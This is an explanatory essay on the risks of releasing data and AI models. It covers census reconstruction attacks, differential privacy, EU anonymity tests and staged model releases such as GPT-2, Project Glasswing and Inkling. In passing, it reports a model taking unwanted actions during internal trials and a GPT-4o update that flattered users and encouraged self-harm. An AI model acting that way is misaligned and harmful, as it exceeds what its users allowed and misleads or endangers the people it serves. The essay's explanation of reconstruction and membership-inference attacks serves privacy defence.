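Britain's Department of Health and Social Care published new guidance in July, *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026). According to Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* (2026), the guidance focuses on the "Five Safes", a framework for judging whether the data, projects, people, settings and outputs are safe. UK Biobank already used that framework. During the years when researchers could download its data, its safe setting was a researcher's own computer system under contract, and it checked outputs by reviewing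 published papers. The framework covers the right questions, but UK Biobank's experience shows that a data holder can answer all five with measures that fail to contain the data.

Inoue and Viberg Johansson (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, conclude that oversight of researchers should continue for as long as they use the data, not end once they have been checked and given access. This oversight would help most on a platform that records what users do.

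The Oversight Committee found "a lack of hard evidence and probabilistic rigour" in research on re-identification. It recommended a study with other data holders that would take account of current and future AI models. It also raised the possibility that an AI model trained on participants' records could later reproduce those records if prompted in the right way. The study will help decide what the platform should allow, but it comes after 12 years of downloads.

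### Which brain data researchers can share

Brain imaging researchers have tried to sort their data by risk before release. In *An expert consensus on identification likelihood in NeuroImaging data*, published in November, Pernet, Arvaneh and colleagues (2026) rated 34 types of data, from raw scans to summary tables. They scored the risks of re-identification and singling out separately, each on a scale of one to five. Singling out means telling one person's data from everyone else's, for example by recognising that two scans in different studies show the same brain.

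The experts first listed and rated the kinds of data they knew. Their answers showed that they had not all been judging the same risk, so they scored the two risks separately in a second round. Small groups then discussed the undecided cases and revised some ratings.

| Class | Number of types | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable | 1 | Unaltered structural scans of the head |
| Distinctive | 20 | Scans with the face removed, maps of one person's brain connections, recordings of electrical activity |
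| Low likelihood | 13 | Maps of activity during a task, connection maps averaged over a group |

Pernet and colleagues conclude that researchers could share between 38% and 67% of the data types with minimal restrictions, subject to safeguards that depend on the context. The lower figure covers the 13 types in the lowest class, and the upper figure adds ten types in the distinctive class that had a borderline score for singling out. Both are shares of a list of formats, so they don't show what proportion of existing brain data is safe to publish.

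Unaltered head scans pose a distinct risk because software can reconstruct the face and compare it with photographs. Pernet and colleagues cite a test on 182 people in which free software correctly matched up to 59% of the reconstructed faces, and commercial systems matched 92% to 98%. The pool included a photograph of every participant, which made the task easier than it would be for a real attacker.

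Removing the face makes scans much harder to identify. In a study the experts cite, altered scans were matched correctly 9.6% of the time with 157 possible matches, 0.8% with 6,500 and 0.03% with 865,000. The last rate is still about 260 times better than guessing, so the altered scans retained some identifying information. An attacker who could narrow the pool by age, sex and hospital would have a success rate closer to 9.6% than to 0.03%. The experts also advise removing the face completely instead of blurring it, because software might reverse the blur. UK Biobank's report describes its own method as blurring.

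The ratings cover only the images, not the ages, diagnoses and questionnaire answers that usually accompany a scan. They also exclude brains with visible abnormalities, which may be easier to recognise. The raters were mostly brain imaging researchers recruited through colleagues. They know the techniques well, but they also benefit when others share data, and a panel of specialists in attacks might have scored some types higher.

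The scores for re-identification are low mainly because there is not yet a database of named people's brains. A map of someone's brain connections can be as distinctive as a fingerprint, but an attacker can't put a name to it without such a database. Pernet and colleagues note that few such data are publicly available and that the ratings may need revision as techniques and reference databases change. Public genealogy databases grew because people wanted to trace their ancestors, and consumer brain scans could become common for reasons just as unrelated to research.

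## The US census, the EU anonymity test and future attackers

A risk rating based on today's reference databases may be wrong in ten years, when the publisher can no longer take the data back. Public bodies have tried two ways to allow for future attackers. For the 2020 census, the US Census Bureau used differential privacy, which limits what any attacker can learn from a publication, however advanced their methods. The European Data Protection Board asks publishers to predict which methods attackers are likely to have.

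### How tables turn back into records

Census tables contain no individual records, but someone with enough tables can often work out the records behind them. Statisticians call this database reconstruction. In an invented example, three people live in a census block, the smallest area for which the Bureau publishes figures, and the Bureau publishes these:

| Group | Number | Mean age | Median age |
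|---|---|---|---|
| All residents | 3 | 40 | 30 |
| Women | 2 | 27 | not published |
| Residents who are not Asian | 2 | 45 | not published |

The three ages add up to 120 and the two women's ages to 54, so the man is 66. Both women must be younger than he is, so the median age of 30 is the older woman's, and the other woman is 24. The ages of the two residents who are not Asian add up to 90, so the 30-year-old woman is Asian. No other set of residents fits the table, even though no row in the table describes a single person.

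Real census tables consist mostly of counts, but the method is the same. Each count gives an equation, and a computer searches for whole numbers of residents of each kind that satisfy all the equations. The attacker can then have the computer look for a different solution. If there is none, the first must be right. The 2010 census gave attackers many equations, because the Bureau published more than 150 billion figures about 309 million people, or nearly 500 per person.

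### The Bureau's attack on its own tables

In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (2023), Abowd, Adams and colleagues, many of whom worked or had worked at the Census Bureau, tested how much those figures revealed. They used 34 of the 180 published sets of tables to reconstruct each person's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. With ages sorted into 38 groups, every reconstructed record was correct in 70% of blocks, and an attacker could verify this from the published tables alone. These blocks held only 97 million people, a little under a third of the population, because small blocks are the easiest to solve.

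Before making its 2010 tables, the Bureau swapped some households' records between places, and it assumed that combining people into totals would hide them. It was much stricter with the individual records it published from the same census, releasing only a 10% sample and naming no area with fewer than 100,000 people. The reconstruction gave outsiders a file that broke both rules, although it still contained the swaps.

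To put names to the records, an attacker needs a file of names, addresses, sexes and ages, such as a commercial database. For each person in the file, the attacker finds the reconstructed record with the same block, sex and age, and reads off the person's race and ethnicity. The Bureau could check these inferences against the confidential answers. *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* (Muralidhar, 2022) cites the Bureau's earlier estimate that an attacker with an accurate file of names could re-identify 179 million people, about 58% of the population.

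Critics replied that much of this success was luck. The demographers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper compared the Bureau's experiment to a clinical trial without a control group, because the Bureau had not shown how well guesswork would do. Take a block of 100 people whose ages are spread evenly over 80 years. A randomly chosen age and sex will match at least one of them with a probability of

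1 − (1 − 1/160)^100 = 47%

An attacker can often guess race and ethnicity too, without reconstructing anything, by picking the most common combination on the block. If 95 of the 100 residents share it, that guess is right for 95 of them.

Abowd and colleagues answered by looking at people whose race or ethnicity differs from the most common one on their block, for whom this guess is always wrong. Between 60.3% and 95.4% of the attacker's inferences about these people were right, depending on how favourable the conditions were. The rate was highest for 3.4 million people who lived in perfectly reconstructed blocks and were the only resident there of their sex and age group.

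This reply answers the objection for the people most exposed, but they are about 1% of the population. The 58% figure is much less impressive because it includes many people whom an attacker could have described correctly by looking at their neighbours. The attack also revealed only race and ethnicity, which a neighbour usually knows. The same method would do more harm if the tables covered something people hide, such as their immigration status.

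Muralidhar also objected that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the published tables, each attaching different identities to the records. The Bureau checked for second solutions and found none for 70% of blocks, at least when ages are grouped, which answers the objection for those blocks. A later critique, *Escalation of Commitment* (2024), concedes that simple arithmetic on a few tables can reconstruct a significant majority of blocks. It argues that vulnerable people were still protected because the Bureau had made every table from swapped records. But the Bureau measured its 95% accuracy against people's actual answers, so swapping had protected only about one in twenty of the people in that group.

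The United States opens individual census records to the public after 72 years, so the 2010 records will open in 2082. Until then, the tables have to withstand every new method of attack. Abowd and colleagues did not use even the strongest attack available in 2023. They left out most of the tables, ignored the information about households and did not try to undo the swaps.

### How differential privacy limits every attacker

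Differential privacy makes a publication nearly as likely to come out the same way whether or not a particular person's data is in it. Let D be the data with that person, D′ the same data without them, and A the random process that turns data into a publication. The process is differentially private if, for every possible publication x,

Pr[A(D) = x] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) = x]

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. The publisher chooses ε, the privacy parameter. A smaller ε means stronger protection.

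To publish the number of Asian residents on a block with ε = 1, the Bureau could add a random whole number to the true count. It would add 0 with a probability of 46%, 1 or −1 with 17% each, 2 or −2 with 6% each, and so on. Suppose an attacker knows that all but one of the residents are not Asian and wants to know whether the remaining one is. The Bureau would publish a count of 1 with a probability of 46% if that resident is Asian and 17% if not, a ratio of 2.72, which is e¹. After seeing a 1, an attacker who previously thought the chances were even can be 73% sure that the resident is Asian. For an attacker who started at 1%, no published count can raise the probability above 2.7%.

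The limit holds for future attackers because they start from the same published count. If two versions of the data are almost equally likely to produce that count, they are almost equally likely to produce whatever anyone later calculates from it. A faster computer or a cleverer algorithm does not change this. Outside data does not weaken the limit either, because it affects only what the attacker believes beforehand:

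odds after seeing the publication ≤ e^ε × odds before

Someone who is already 90% sure from another source can reach 96% using a publication at ε = 1. Differential privacy limits how much this publication can add, but it doesn't reduce the certainty that came from the other source.

The noise reduces accuracy by an amount that depends on ε. In the table, the error is the standard deviation of the noise in a single count.

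| ε | Most an attacker can believe, starting from 1% | Error in one count |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 14 people |
| 1 | 2.7% | 1.4 people |
| 5 | 60% | 0.1 people |
| 10 | 99.6% | 0.01 people |

An error of 14 people hardly matters in a city of 100,000 but makes the figures for a block of 20 useless. At ε = 10 the count is almost always exact, but the privacy guarantee offers almost no protection.

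The mathematics does not determine the right value. Brännvall and colleagues cite guidance from the US standards agency NIST that values below 1 are generally considered reasonable, and that values towards 20 do not always protect people in practice. They know of no data protection authority that has set a value. For the data used to redraw voting districts after the 2020 census, the Bureau chose a total of 19.61, which in principle lets an attacker's odds grow more than 300 million times. It spread that total over many tables and levels of geography, so one table reveals far less. Still, the formula alone is little reassurance about the 2020 data. Abowd and colleagues provide better evidence. They attacked the new system and found that their reconstruction method failed, though this tested one kind of attack and does not guarantee protection against others.

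Repeated releases weaken the protection because their ε values add up. Ten tables about the same people, each published at ε = 1, together allow as much privacy loss as one table at ε = 10. An agency therefore has to fix a total in advance and stop publishing when it reaches that total, even if a later government or researcher has a good reason to want another table.

The guarantee also doesn't cover anything an attacker could have learned without the person's own data. If a table shows that 95% of a block's residents are Hispanic, a stranger can guess that a particular resident is too, whether or not that resident filled in the form. Relatives' data can also reveal something about a person, as in genealogy databases. If the guarantee covers single records, ε overstates the protection for someone with many records in the data.

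### The ban on statistical noise

In June 2026 the US government banned the method from new census publications. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) prohibits the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis from adding random values to any statistical product. The agencies should protect people by coarsening the figures, for example by rounding them or combining groups, and may withhold figures only as a last resort. According to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026), the order took effect immediately, with no opportunity for public comment.

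The U.S. Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains that the ban covers synthetic data and record swapping as well as differential privacy. The Bureau used swapping in the censuses from 1990 to 2010. Johnson and Bowen, in *Commerce’s Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*, say the order moves the Bureau back towards the standards of the 1980 census. The order applies only to new products, so the 2020 figures stay as they are.

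The Bureau's stated reason for the change is accuracy, because people had complained that noise made its figures less accurate and less trustworthy. The errors in the table show that this complaint is fair for small places. But coarse figures are also less informative, and they don't reliably protect anyone. *An American privacy emergency* (Dwork, 2026) uses breweries to show this. Cynthia Dwork co-invented differential privacy, and other leading researchers signed her post.

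In a version of her example with numbers added, the towns of North Bend and South Bend each have one brewery and one bottling company. To hide the individual firms, the Bureau publishes only totals for pairs of them. The two firms in North Bend employ 50 people, and the two bottling companies employ 25. The two firms with public shareholders, the North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler, employ 55. The first and last totals add up to 105, which counts the North Bend brewery twice and each bottling company once. Subtracting the 25 bottling workers leaves 80, which is twice the brewery's workforce, so the three totals together show that it employs 40 people.

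Coarsening can work if an agency publishes few enough tables, but it has no counterpart to ε for deciding when to stop. Its advantage under uncertainty is that an agency can start with coarse tables and publish finer ones later, if it has kept the original data, whereas it can never withdraw fine ones. However, states have to redraw their districts soon after each census and cannot wait for better methods. Wang (2026), in *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*, reported that the order may reduce the data available for redistricting.

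Dwork attributes the order to politics. She quotes an explainer in which the Center for Renewing America, a group founded by the White House budget director Russell Vought, complained that even if the census asked about citizenship, differential privacy would make it "impossible to ascertain the status of individuals". The explainer shows what some supporters of a ban wanted from it, but the order does not mention citizenship or any wish to identify people. It also leaves in force the federal law that forbids the Bureau to publish anything that identifies a person's answers.

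Opponents of the noise have also gone to court. According to Loyola Law School's *Univ. of S. Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick*, a federal court in Florida dismissed their challenge to the 2020 census in February 2026 because they sued too late. They filed an amended complaint and, after another ruling in July, appealed to the Supreme Court.

The order soon disrupted the American Community Survey, the Bureau's large yearly household survey. In August the U.S. Census Bureau (2026) said it could not yet give a release date for the 2025 results because it was still looking for methods that complied with the order. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organisations, objected in September to what it called an indefinite delay. The Bureau expects to finish adapting the survey by 2029 and plans to release trial data for the 2030 census in mid-2027.

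Hart's *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (2026) reported that the Bureau's leaders said at a conference on 2 August that they were not discontinuing any products. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026) reported that they also conceded they would be unable to publish some data. Both can be true, since the Bureau can keep a product but publish fewer tables in it.

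### The EU test for anonymous data

EU data protection law does not apply to anonymous information, so a publisher that can show its data is anonymous avoids most of the law's duties. The EDPB adopted Guidelines 02/2026 for consultation on 7 July 2026 to explain when data qualifies. The final text does not appear to be out yet, and Brännvall and colleagues were still using the July draft in November.

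Under the draft, data is anonymous if the likelihood of identifying anyone is insignificant in practice, given the means that people are reasonably likely to use. A publisher can show this with three criteria:

- No Record Isolation: no combination of details in the data is unique to one person.
- No Linkage: nobody can match a record to other data about the same person.
- No Inference: nobody can use the data to learn something about a particular person that they could not have learned from general knowledge or from the population at large.

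Data that meets all three is anonymous. If it fails one, the publisher has to examine whether someone could really identify a person that way. The third criterion resembles differential privacy, because the EDPB suggests comparing what can be inferred from the data with and without the person's record. But the EDPB never mentions differential privacy in the guidelines and sets no numerical limit.

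The standard requires the likelihood to be insignificant for every person in the dataset, and an attack can count as successful even if it exposes only one. However, the attacker must have good reason to believe the result. In one of the EDPB's examples, an attack estimates the salaries of everyone in a large organisation but is reliable for only one employee. It does not count as successful because the attacker cannot tell which employee that is. By this reasoning, the most damaging result of the census study is that an attacker can tell which blocks are perfectly reconstructed. The 2010 tables would probably fail the EU test for that reason, even if guessing did as well on average.

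Paragraph 29 covers future attackers by including "reasonably foreseeable technological developments", along with the technology available at the time, among the factors that determine which means are reasonably likely to be used. The EDPB does not say how many years ahead a publisher should look or how it should treat a method that nobody has described. A company that published anonymised interviews in 2015 could have foreseen faster computers and larger databases, but hardly that a language model would identify speakers from their stories for a few dollars.

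If a publisher's prediction is wrong, paragraph 35 applies. Once the likelihood of identification is no longer insignificant, the data becomes personal again, and the organisation is accountable for any processing of it. This rule works well for data behind a query service, because the operator can still change or close the service. It also helps somewhat after full publication, because European universities and companies that hold copies would need a legal basis to keep using them, and hosting sites would have a reason to remove the file.

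But the rule affects only people who know that the data's status has changed and who care about the law. The publisher usually has no list of those who downloaded the file, and some of them live outside the EU. Someone who wants to expose a neighbour will not stop because the file has a new legal status. The change may go unnoticed, because regular reassessment is only a recommendation and organisations that judged their data anonymous under the earlier 2014 opinion do not have to assess it again under the new guidelines. Organisations also have a reason not to look for weaknesses in their old releases, because doing so may give them new duties.

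The rule can achieve more before publication if the prospect of later liability makes publishers choose a safer form of release. Brännvall and colleagues point out that a secure environment makes it much easier to predict future methods of attack. If a researcher's access ends in two years, the holder only has to foresee two years of new methods, whereas a published file remains exposed to new methods indefinitely.

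The EDPB recommends a safety margin, which a publisher can build in by testing its data against a stronger attacker than it expects, such as one with more outside data. Brännvall and colleagues warn that such a margin may not cover a better method of attack. They see formal guarantees such as differential privacy as the alternative for releases that no one can withdraw, because those guarantees do not depend on the attacker's method.

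### What a failed attack proves

Most publishers have no formal guarantee and rely on tests in which someone tries to re-identify people and fails. Such a failure may mean that the data is safe. It may also mean that the attack was weak, or that the test covered too few people to notice a leak. Brännvall and colleagues distinguish three kinds of evidence:

| Kind of evidence | Example | What it can establish |
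|---|---|---|
| Formal | A proof that a process is differentially private | An upper limit on what any attacker can learn |
| Empirical | An attempted attack | Success shows a leak; failure shows only that this attack found none |
| Indirect | Documentation of how a publisher prepared the data | Support for a judgement, with no measurement or limit |

They use an example to show why a failed attack is weak evidence that a release is safe. A tester has 1,000 records that went into a release and runs a membership inference attack, which tries to tell whether a given record was among the data used. The test on allele frequencies by Homer and colleagues was an attack of this kind. When nothing has leaked, the tester's attack wrongly flags one record in 1,000, so the tester expects one flag by chance. Three or more flags would occur by chance in 8% of tests, and four or more in 1.9%. If the tester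 accepts a false alarm in at most 5% of tests, it takes at least four flags to count as evidence of a leak.

The detection limit is the smallest leak that would produce those four flags in at least 95% of tests. If the attack detects every exposed record, the limit is 0.67% of the records, or about seven people. The limit rises to 13 or 14 people if the attack detects half of the exposed records, and to 68 if it detects one in ten. A smaller leak may well go unnoticed, and the tester would report finding nothing.

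A larger test detects a smaller share of exposed records but a larger number of people, even when the attack recognises all of them:

| Records tested | Flags needed | Smallest leak the test reliably finds |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.67%, or about 7 people |
| 10,000 | 16 | 0.13%, or about 13 people |
| 100,000 | 118 | 0.036%, or about 36 people |

This is a problem for the EU test, which requires the risk to be insignificant for each person. Even if the attack produces only one flag, the number expected by chance, that result is compatible with nearly four exposed people in 1,000, and with more if the attack misses some of them.

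Small choices by the tester can also greatly change the result. Some attacks train extra models to learn how a model behaves on records it has and has not seen. In one of Brännvall and colleagues' experiments, an attack with 64 such models identified 12.9% of the training records at a fixed rate of false alarms. With eight models, one version of the same attack identified 2.7%. A publisher with a small budget might therefore underestimate the risk of a release almost fivefold. Averages can also hide the risk to individual records. Brännvall and colleagues cite a study in which an attack identified 4% of all records but found the most exposed one 99.9% of the time.

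Brännvall and colleagues want testers to first validate their methods on cases where they know the answer, as laboratories do. A tester can plant invented records in the data before the publisher processes it and see how many the attack finds. If the attack misses most of them, its failure to find real records is little evidence that those records are safe. But real people at risk may not resemble the planted records, and a method validated on one dataset may not work on the next. The test in which a team matched only two of about 15,000 Safe Harbor health records is similarly hard to interpret without an estimate of how many identifiable patients the team would have missed.

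Indirect evidence is easier to gather and is sometimes enough to reveal a bad release. If a model performs much better on the records it was trained on than on new ones, it has probably retained details of individuals. But a model that performs equally well on both may still expose a few unusual people. A hospital that publishes a handful of coefficients calculated from several thousand patients can make a good case that the risk is low, but Brännvall and colleagues leave open whether that case is enough without a test.

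The kinds of evidence are most useful together, because a proof gives an upper limit on what a release reveals and a successful attack gives a lower one. The two limits can be far apart when a publisher has to choose a large ε to keep its results usable, as the Census Bureau did in 2020. A test then shows how much current attackers can extract, but only the proof limits what future attackers can extract.

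Testers also need the original data, to know whose records were in it and to compare results with and without a given person. Privacy rules often encourage organisations to delete such data once they have finished with it. If a stronger attack appears after the data is deleted, the publisher can check its old report for a similar test but can no longer rerun it.

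## Staged release of language models, from GPT-2 to Inkling

A company that keeps its language model on its own computers can repeat old tests whenever a stronger method appears. It can also widen access in steps and decide after each one whether to continue. OpenAI made this practice, called staged release, widely known in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that continues the text a user gives it.

### GPT-2 in four sizes

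OpenAI trained GPT-2 in four sizes and published the weights of the smallest first. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the nine months that followed.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters in the published model | What else OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A paper on GPT-2 |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes |
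| August | 774 million | A model contract for sharing unreleased models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A program that detects GPT-2's text |

OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2 because it feared that people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or flood social media with abuse. Larger models wrote more coherently, so OpenAI hoped to learn from releasing the smaller ones first, when misuse would do less harm. It also wanted to give people time to become more suspicious of what they read.

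OpenAI could not undo a release, so at each stage it could only decide whether to publish the next size. Meanwhile, it gave four research groups access to unreleased versions, either under contract or through a secure interface. One group, at Cornell University, asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's news stories on a scale of ten. OpenAI reported scores of 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the largest. The small difference between the last two made OpenAI more willing to publish the full model.

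Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on four kinds of extremist writing, including white supremacist and jihadist texts, and it produced propaganda consistent with each ideology. Fine-tuning also made the model's text harder for an existing detector to recognise. Of the other two groups, the one at the University of Oregon studied the model's biases, and the one at the University of Texas studied how well statistical methods could detect its text.

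OpenAI's best detector was right about 95% of the time, but OpenAI had estimated in August that a useful one would need to be right at least 99.9% of the time. Suppose that 1% of the posts on a website are machine-written and that the detector misclassifies 5% of both machine-written and human-written posts. Out of 10,000 posts, it would flag 95 of the 100 machine-written ones and 495 that people wrote, so about five in six flagged posts would be human-written.

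The detection work also showed that tests on a small model can overstate how easy it will be to detect text from a larger one. A simpler detector correctly recognised 88% of texts from the smallest GPT-2, released in February, but only 74% of texts from the largest, released in November.

OpenAI looked for misuse by monitoring public websites and forums where people organise hate campaigns or spread disinformation. It found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, mostly from people who did not seem to understand the technology, but no code or campaigns. Solaiman and colleagues admit that this monitoring would probably miss governments and skilled criminals. It also could not show what people would do with the full model, because OpenAI had not yet released it.

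By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish his copy but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Students at Brown University published theirs, partly to show that it could be done. Their release is an example of the unilateralist's curse. By November, others had released language models larger than GPT-2. OpenAI went ahead with the last stage anyway, to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

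### Needless alarm or cheap rehearsal

Oren Etzioni, who then led the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual approach but doubted whether "all the fanfare was warranted". His own institute had staged the release of a similar model, Grover, with less publicity. The publicity around GPT-2 may have created some of the danger, since Solaiman and colleagues attributed the early talk of misuse to media coverage. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, replied that the field would one day have to handle much riskier research and needed examples to learn from.

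OpenAI later moved closer to the critics. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company wrote that it had treated GPT-2 with "outsized caution" because it used to expect AI to become transformative in one sudden jump. It now expects gradual progress, in which developers learn to make the next system safe by deploying the current one. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release and since left the company, objected to this account in Fortune (2025). He said that OpenAI had released GPT-2 incrementally and shared what it learned at each step, which is exactly the approach it now recommends.

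Brundage is right about the method, and the rehearsal put little burden on researchers, since most waited nine months at most for the full model and could study smaller versions in the meantime. But it is hard to find a decision that the findings changed. In August OpenAI said that the research on credibility had made it more cautious about releasing language models, but it published the next size in the same announcement. In November the research made it less cautious, and it published the last size. OpenAI had said that a partner's findings or signs of misuse might change the plan, but it didn't specify what kind of finding would be enough.

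### How the stages work now

With its next model, GPT-3, OpenAI began to stage access instead of releasing progressively larger versions. From 2020, outsiders could use the model through OpenAI's servers but could not download it. OpenAI (2024) told the US government that it chose this approach because it could not predict how people would use the model and wanted to be able to change the terms.

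Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* sets out a fuller series of stages. The company, which develops open-weight models, does not treat the stages as a fixed sequence or assume that every model should reach the last one.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it is likely to miss | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early access for defenders | Weaknesses in other people's systems that need repair | How attackers would use the model | Yes, except for what users have learned |
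| Monitored public access | Unexpected uses and common kinds of misuse | What people would do unobserved and without safeguards | Yes, except for answers already given |
| Hosted fine-tuning, in which users retrain a model that stays on the developer's servers | What the model can do after retraining | Changes that the service does not allow | Yes, unless the service lets users export the weights |
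| Access to internals for vetted researchers | How the safeguards work and how easily they fail | Methods that the researchers do not think of | Only if no copy leaves the developer's control |
| Open weights | What thousands of users can build or break | Private use, which nobody can monitor | No |

Developers have learned things from giving the public access to models through a server that they did not learn from their own tests. After two years of running such a service, OpenAI reported that misuse often differed from the kinds it had feared most. With Microsoft's help, it also caught hackers working for several governments who were using its models. It cut off their access, which would have been impossible if the hackers had downloaded the weights.

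Even a very narrow release stage can reveal new problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a few of its own staff tried a model built for long tasks. The model took unwanted actions of kinds that the tests before deployment had not caught. OpenAI suspended access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring of whole tasks and then restored access for a limited group.

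Hosted fine-tuning comes closest to showing what will happen after the weights are public. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a developer who uses this stage as a trial will not want to block harmful training data, because it needs to see realistic misuse. They also discuss split deployment, in which users run part of a model while the developer keeps the other layers on its servers. The constant traffic between the two parts makes this slow, and researchers don't yet know how easily an attacker could reconstruct the missing layers of a large model.

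Developers have reversed hosted releases several times. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. The company went back to the old version. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the company was switching off both models for everyone to be sure of complying. Anthropic disputed that the weakness behind the order was serious. Fortune (2026) reported that access returned about two weeks later. When a release can be reversed, customers can lose a service overnight for reasons that may turn out to be poor.

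A hosted stage can also end before the developer intends. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service in 2022 before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked twelve days later.

### Project Glasswing

The largest trial of early access for defenders began on 7 April 2026. Anthropic had found that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. One flaw it found had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company withheld the model from the public but gave it to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It offered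 them up to $100 million in free use so that they could repair their systems before attackers got similar tools.

In an update with the same title, Anthropic reported on 22 May that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in a previous version with the help of an earlier Anthropic model. Progress was much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source projects, but only 75 of those flaws had been patched, and some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

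On 2 June 2026, Anthropic gave early access to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It predicted that many competitors would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and said it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough for a public release. One week later, it announced Fable 5, a version of the model with safeguards, for general use. The first partners therefore had access nine weeks before the public, and they kept an advantage after that because their version had fewer restrictions.

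In October Anthropic said at least 129,000 verified flaws were found between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). The figure comes from a survey of some of the partners, and outsiders can't check it. They can check some of the work on open-source software, where the results are less impressive. By 2 November Anthropic (2026) had listed 37,966 suspected flaws on its public dashboard. It had reported 5,087 of them to maintainers, who had patched 629, or about 12%.

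Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, counted even fewer fixes. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported that he found only 217 flaws marked as fixed, along with 1,654 duplicates, on Anthropic's public list of individual findings. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) had already reported 202 fixes on the list and 421 on the dashboard. Garrity also found that Claude had rated 91.5% of a set of flaws as serious, while the maintainers gave that rating to 51.3%.

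The dashboard's figures imply about 26 patches a week between early September and early November. At that rate, maintainers would need more than three years to work through the other 4,458 reports, far longer than the 6 to 12 months Anthropic expected the lead to last. The true backlog is smaller because many reports are wrong. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, examined 34 of the 45 he received and found that 19 described no vulnerability. But sorting out false reports also takes time that maintainers need for repairs.

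The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that Anthropic withheld the details and expected people to trust it. Anthropic has a reasonable excuse, since publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. It has partly met the objection by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of each listed finding, which will let anyone confirm later that it has not changed the details. The fingerprints don't help outsiders judge the total for the partners' private software, where most of the benefit probably lies because companies can repair their own code without waiting for a volunteer.

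Nobody has shown how many attacks the head start prevented. Garrity found that attackers had exploited only 2 of 300 published flaws credited to Anthropic or its partners. The repairs may have come in time, or few of these flaws may have been worth attacking.

Early access also gives the developer power over the security industry. *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (Axios, 2026) observed that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) had proposed that a neutral board should choose who gets access, partly so that testers would not fear losing it if they published unflattering results. Anthropic said in April that an independent body might be best placed to do this work in the medium term, but it still runs the application process. Since October, applicants have been able to choose from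 three tiers. In a test of 50 hacking tasks on one model, the safeguards blocked all 50 for ordinary users, 46 in the lowest tier and none in the middle tier. Independent researchers and open-source maintainers can apply as individuals only for the lowest tier.

### Tests before open weights

Before releasing open weights, a developer has to find out what people could do with the model once they have removed its safeguards. In July 2026, Thinking Machines explained how it had done this for Inkling and a smaller version, Inkling-Small. It first ran its own tests on dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and hacking, on harmful requests, and on combinations of text, images and sound in 17 languages. Both models performed much like other open-weight models.

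Four outside organisations then tested Inkling. Scale AI looked for general misuse and Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, such as people at risk of suicide. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. None found a capability that would meaningfully increase risk beyond that of existing open models, or safeguards meaningfully weaker than theirs.

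Finally, the company retrained both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated the tests on weapons and hacking. The retrained versions were no more capable than existing open models. Thinking Machines concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add materially to the risk those models already posed. This judgement of marginal risk depends on which models other developers have already released.

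*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss before releasing it in 2025. The researchers removed the model's refusals and also trained it to be as good as possible at tasks related to creating biological threats, with the help of a web browser, and at hacking exercises. The retrained model was still weaker than o3, a model that OpenAI hosted and had rated below its own threshold for high risk. In biology, gpt-oss might be slightly more capable than other open models. OpenAI took these results into account when it decided to release the model.

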